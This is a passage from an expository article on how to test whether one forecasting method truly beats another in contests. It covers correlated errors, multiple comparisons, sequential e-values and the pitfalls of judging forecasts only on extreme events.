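| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.27 | 1.79 | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 1.41 | 1.27 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.52 | 1.35 | 1.23 | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.04 | 1.81 | 1.58 | 1.40 |

Ashley concludes that a 20% improvement typically needs more than 100 periods to be significant. Methods with similar errors are easier to compare, because chance affects their scores in mostly the same way. Correlation from one period to the next makes the comparison harder. The figures also understate how many rounds a contest needs, because a method whose true advantage only equals the threshold for significance has roughly an even chance of reaching it.

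### When rounds overlap

If the horizon is longer than the interval between rounds, entrants issue new forecasts before they know how the last ones turned out. For example, suppose entrants forecast flu admissions four weeks ahead every week, and admissions unexpectedly surge in week 10. The forecasts issued in weeks 6 to 9, which cover weeks 10 to 13, will probably all be too low because they were made before the surge. A method that handles surges badly then loses four rounds in a row because of one event.

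In general, if the outcome arrives h rounds after the forecast, even the best possible forecasts can have correlated errors in rounds up to h − 1 apart. The usual correction replaces the variance in the standard error with

γ₀ + 2 × (γ₁ + γ₂ + … + γₕ₋₁),

where γ₀ is the variance of the differences and γₖ is the covariance between differences k rounds apart. For the Rodeo's forecasts of weeks 5-6, h is 3. If neighbouring differences have a correlation of 0.3, and those two rounds apart 0.1, the variance is multiplied by 1 + 2 × (0.3 + 0.1) = 1.8. The 26 rounds are then worth about 14 independent ones, and the contest in the example would need about 510 rounds, or nearly 20 years.

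Analysts often add a correction for small samples, which multiplies the statistic by

√[(n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n) / n].

*Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a study of whether machine learning forecasts inflation better than a traditional equation, uses both corrections on samples of 204 to 208 observations. It also tests each model's errors on real-time data against its errors on revised data, a comparison that would suit the epidemic hubs. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026), a similar study of Canada, compares the corrected statistic with Student's t distribution, whose threshold is above 1.96 in small samples. With 26 rounds and h = 3, the correction factor is 0.90 and the threshold is 2.06, so the uncorrected statistic has to reach about 2.3.

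These corrections assume that differences h or more rounds apart are uncorrelated, which may be false when one of the methods is a naive benchmark, such as climatology during an El Niño. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (2024) warns that the Diebold-Mariano test can then find differences that don't exist or miss real ones. In the paper's example, which compares inflation forecasts with two naive benchmarks, the test failed because the benchmarks were poor forecasts. The paper recommends keeping the test but first checking that the correlation between differences fades quickly.

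The seven-year replay of the Rodeo suggests that such long correlations may matter. The ensemble's lead over the government model in temperature at weeks 3-4 had a standard deviation of 0.14 between years. That figure would have been only 0.06 if the 26 rounds in a year were independent and the lead had a standard deviation of 0.3 between rounds. Either the standard deviation between rounds was much larger than 0.3, or good and bad spells lasted for months. Treating each year as a single observation allows for both possibilities. The average lead of 0.059 then has a standard error of 0.053, so it is not statistically significant.

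### Hundreds of places, one round

Suppose a contest scores squared error at 514 grid points, and the difference between two methods' scores at each point has a standard deviation of 1. Over 26 rounds there are 13,364 differences. If an analyst treated them as independent, the standard error of their average would be 0.009, and a lead of 0.05 would look nearly six standard errors wide.

Now suppose that the differences at any two points in the same round have a correlation of 0.1, because the points share the same weather. The number of independent points that the 514 are worth is

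514 ÷ (1 + 513 × 0.1) ≈ 10.

The regional average then has a standard deviation of 0.32 per round, and the lead of 0.05 is only 0.8 standard errors. More grid points would hardly help, because with a correlation of 0.1 between them, even infinitely many are equivalent to only ten independent ones.

The simplest remedy is to average the differences over all places, then test the resulting series of one number per round. Researchers who forecast electricity prices do this with the 24 hourly prices of the next day. *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020) describes a joint version of the Diebold-Mariano test that uses one difference per day, alongside separate tests for each hour. The separate tests show at which hours a method is better, but they don't provide 24 independent pieces of evidence because they are related.

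### Many entrants

When two forecasters are equally skilled, a test at the 5% level still finds a significant difference one time in 20 on average. If 20 entrants are all equal in skill to the benchmark, and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will differ significantly from it. Comparing every pair of the 20 takes 190 tests, of which nine or ten on average would be significant by chance.

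The simplest correction, named after Carlo Bonferroni, divides the 5% significance level by the number of tests. For 20 comparisons with a benchmark, the threshold rises from 1.96 to 3.02, and the number of rounds needed in the first example rises from about 280 to 540. Comparing all 190 pairs takes about 730 rounds. The correction also applies to less obvious comparisons, such as trying several start dates for the evaluation and reporting only the most favourable one.

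The analyses of M4 and M5 used a method called *multiple comparisons with the best*. In its usual form for forecasting contests, the analyst ranks the methods on each series, averages each method's ranks, and draws an interval of the same width around every average. If a method's interval overlaps that of the top method, the two are not significantly different. Two intervals stop overlapping when the average ranks differ by more than

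q × √[K(K + 1) / (12N)],

where K is the number of methods, N is the number of series or rounds, and q comes from a statistical table (4.47 for ten methods at the 5% level). Ten methods ranked over 26 rounds have to differ by about 2.7 places to be distinguishable. Over 30,490 series, the number of product-store series in M5, a gap of 0.08 places is enough.

That second figure is far too small for predicting which method will do best next month, because the formula treats the M5 series as independent even though they shared one test window.

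The method identifies the group of entrants who cannot be reliably distinguished from the leader on the available data. In a short contest, this group may include most of the field. Reporting it is more informative than naming a winner, since Aldous found that the most accurate entrants may almost never finish first.

### Checking a live leaderboard

The tests so far assume that the analyst fixes the number of rounds in advance and looks at the result once. A live leaderboard encourages people to look after every round and to announce a winner when the gap first becomes significant. Each additional look raises the chance that a gap due to luck will appear significant.

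Henzi and Ziegel (2022), in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance*, simulated two equally good forecasters over 600 rounds. A test at the 5% level found a difference in 12% of the simulations when the analyst also checked after 150, 300 and 450 rounds, and in up to 15% with more checks. With 50 evenly spaced checks, the false positive rate is about 32%, and an analyst who never stopped checking would eventually find a significant difference between any two equal forecasters. False positives also become more common when researchers first try a method on a small part of the data and continue only if it looks promising.

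One solution is to measure the evidence with an *e-value*, a nonnegative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true. It works like the money held by a gambler who starts with $1 and bets against the hypothesis.

Suppose a benchmark gives rain a 30% chance and a new method gives it 50%. The benchmark has the better expected Brier score if the true probability is below 40%, the midpoint of the two forecasts. A gambler who doubts the benchmark takes a bet that multiplies the gambler's money by 1.25 if it rains and by 0.83 if it does not. If the true probability is 40%, the expected multiplier is 0.4 × 1.25 + 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 1, so the gambler breaks even on average. If it is lower, the gambler loses money on average. The gambler then bets the resulting money on the next round.

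If the benchmark is at least as good in every round, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. An analyst can therefore check after every round and reject the hypothesis as soon as the e-value reaches 20, while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5% or less.

This freedom reduces statistical power somewhat. If the true probability of rain were 50% in every round of the example, an ordinary one-sided test planned for 155 rounds would detect the new method's advantage 80% of the time. The e-value would reach 20 by round 155 about 65% of the time. On real rain forecasts for four European airports, Henzi and Ziegel found that e-values and ordinary tests mostly led to the same conclusions.

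Choe and Ramdas (2023), in *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, point out that Henzi and Ziegel's test examines only whether the benchmark is at least as good in *every* round. A new method that is slightly better on Sundays and much worse on other days could therefore lead to a rejection. Choe and Ramdas instead test whether one forecaster is better on average. For next-day rain forecasts in Frankfurt, the e-value was over 100 against the hypothesis that one correction method was at least as good as another in every round, but only 1.3 against the hypothesis that it was at least as good on average.

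They also construct *confidence sequences*, which are intervals for the average score difference up to each round. A 95% confidence sequence has a 95% chance of containing the true value in all rounds at once, whereas an ordinary 95% interval has that chance only at one planned moment. Anyone can therefore check the sequence after every round. It doesn't require the differences to behave the same way over time, so it still works if entrants change their methods. The standard version requires scores with fixed limits, such as the Brier score.

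Choe and Ramdas applied the method to 25,165 Major League Baseball games from 2010 to 2019, comparing the forecasts of the website FiveThirtyEight with probabilities from betting odds. The odds had a better average Brier score, by 0.0006 to 0.0027, with an e-value of 2,979. The confidence sequence consistently favoured the odds only after about 10,000 games, or roughly four seasons. Few forecasting contests will ever have that many separate outcomes.

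### Continuous checking at longer horizons

The gambler must know the result of one bet before placing the next. When the outcome arrives three rounds after the forecast, analysts can split the rounds into three sequences (1, 4, 7 and so on; 2, 5, 8 and so on; and 3, 6, 9 and so on), run a separate gambler on each, and average the three results.

*Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel, 2021) developed this approach to test whether outcomes occur as often as forecasters say they will. The average e-value of h gamblers does not have the same guarantee under continuous checking, so the threshold has to rise by a factor of 2.72 × ln(h). With three gamblers, it rises from 20 to about 60. A year of the Rodeo's forecasts for weeks 5-6 would give each gambler only eight or nine bets, so the average would rarely reach the threshold even if the difference between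 two methods were large.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, used the method on monthly forecasts for the United States, the euro area and Switzerland. They tested whether the forecasts' stated uncertainty was correct, not which model was best. One euro-area model, which summarises many economic series in a few common factors, passed an ordinary test over the whole period with a p-value of 0.815. Its e-value for forecasts one month ahead stayed near 1 for years, then climbed to about 10 million after inflation surged in 2022, when the model's forecasts were too narrow. The ordinary test missed this failure because it averaged it with the earlier years of good forecasts.

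E-values are less able to detect errors at longer horizons. Forecasts 12 months ahead need 12 separate sequences, so the 175 euro-area forecasts give fewer than 15 each, and the threshold is nearly seven times as high. For US forecasts that assumed inflation would not change, an ordinary test found clear errors at longer horizons (p-values of 0.001 to 0.005), while the e-values gave weaker and weaker evidence. A falling e-value also doesn't prove that forecasts have improved. It tracks the money of a gambler who bets on the kind of error seen so far, so it also falls if the forecasts go wrong in a new way.

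### Judging only the extreme events

Users often care most about floods, surges and crashes, but competitions provide the least evidence about how well these are forecast. Suppose two teams issue 95% intervals for hospital admissions with the same centre, one 40 admissions wide and the other 50. Under the interval score that the epidemic hubs use, the narrower interval scores 10 points better whenever the outcome falls inside both. After 20 such rounds it leads by 200 points, and because the difference has not varied, the Diebold-Mariano statistic is infinite. But a single outcome beyond both intervals adds 200 more points to the narrower interval's penalty than to the wider one's, because its edge is 5 admissions further from the outcome and each admission adds 40 points. That equals the lead built up over the 20 rounds.

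In a comparison of tail forecasts, the effective sample size is the number of misses, not the number of rounds. *Comparing tail forecasts* (2026) shows that no valid test has much power when the expected number of misses is small, and that the Diebold-Mariano test may then favour the narrower interval regardless of which forecast is better. It did so in 12% of samples in simulated forecasts of a 1% tail over 250 rounds.

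Scoring only the rounds in which something extreme happened is not a good way around this, because it has the same flaw as ranking epidemic models by their forecasts of turning points. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) uses a simulation to show how misleading the results can be. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, which makes up a third of the variance, and an unpredictable part. One forecaster knows the predictable part exactly, a second always forecasts the long-run average of 0, and an "extremist" always adds 2.5 to the first forecaster's number.

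| Forecaster | Mean squared error, all rounds | Mean squared error, highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Always forecasts 0 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest 5% of outcomes. When the outcome is 2, for example, the predictable part averages 0.67 and the rest is luck. The best possible forecast is therefore too low by 1.33 on average, while the extremist's forecast averages 3.17, which is too high by only 1.17.

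Good forecasters therefore look too cautious if people judge them only after extreme events, and *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that this gives them a reason to exaggerate. As an example of how severe the pressure can be, Lerch and colleagues cite the Italian scientists whom a court convicted of manslaughter in 2012 for not warning the public of the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. The scientists were acquitted in 2015.

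Analysts can avoid favoring forecasters who always predict extreme events by choosing rounds based only on what was known on the issue date. For heavy rain, Henzi and Ziegel compare two methods only on days when at least one of them gave it a probability of 50% or more. Those days include false alarms, which count against a forecaster who always predicts heavy rain.

Another solution is a weighted proper score, which uses every round but counts only the probabilities given to extreme outcomes. In the simulation, the extremist gives an average probability of about 80% to outcomes that occur 5% of the time. Over all rounds, the extremist's Brier score for those outcomes is at least 0.57, while a forecaster who always gives 5% scores 0.05.
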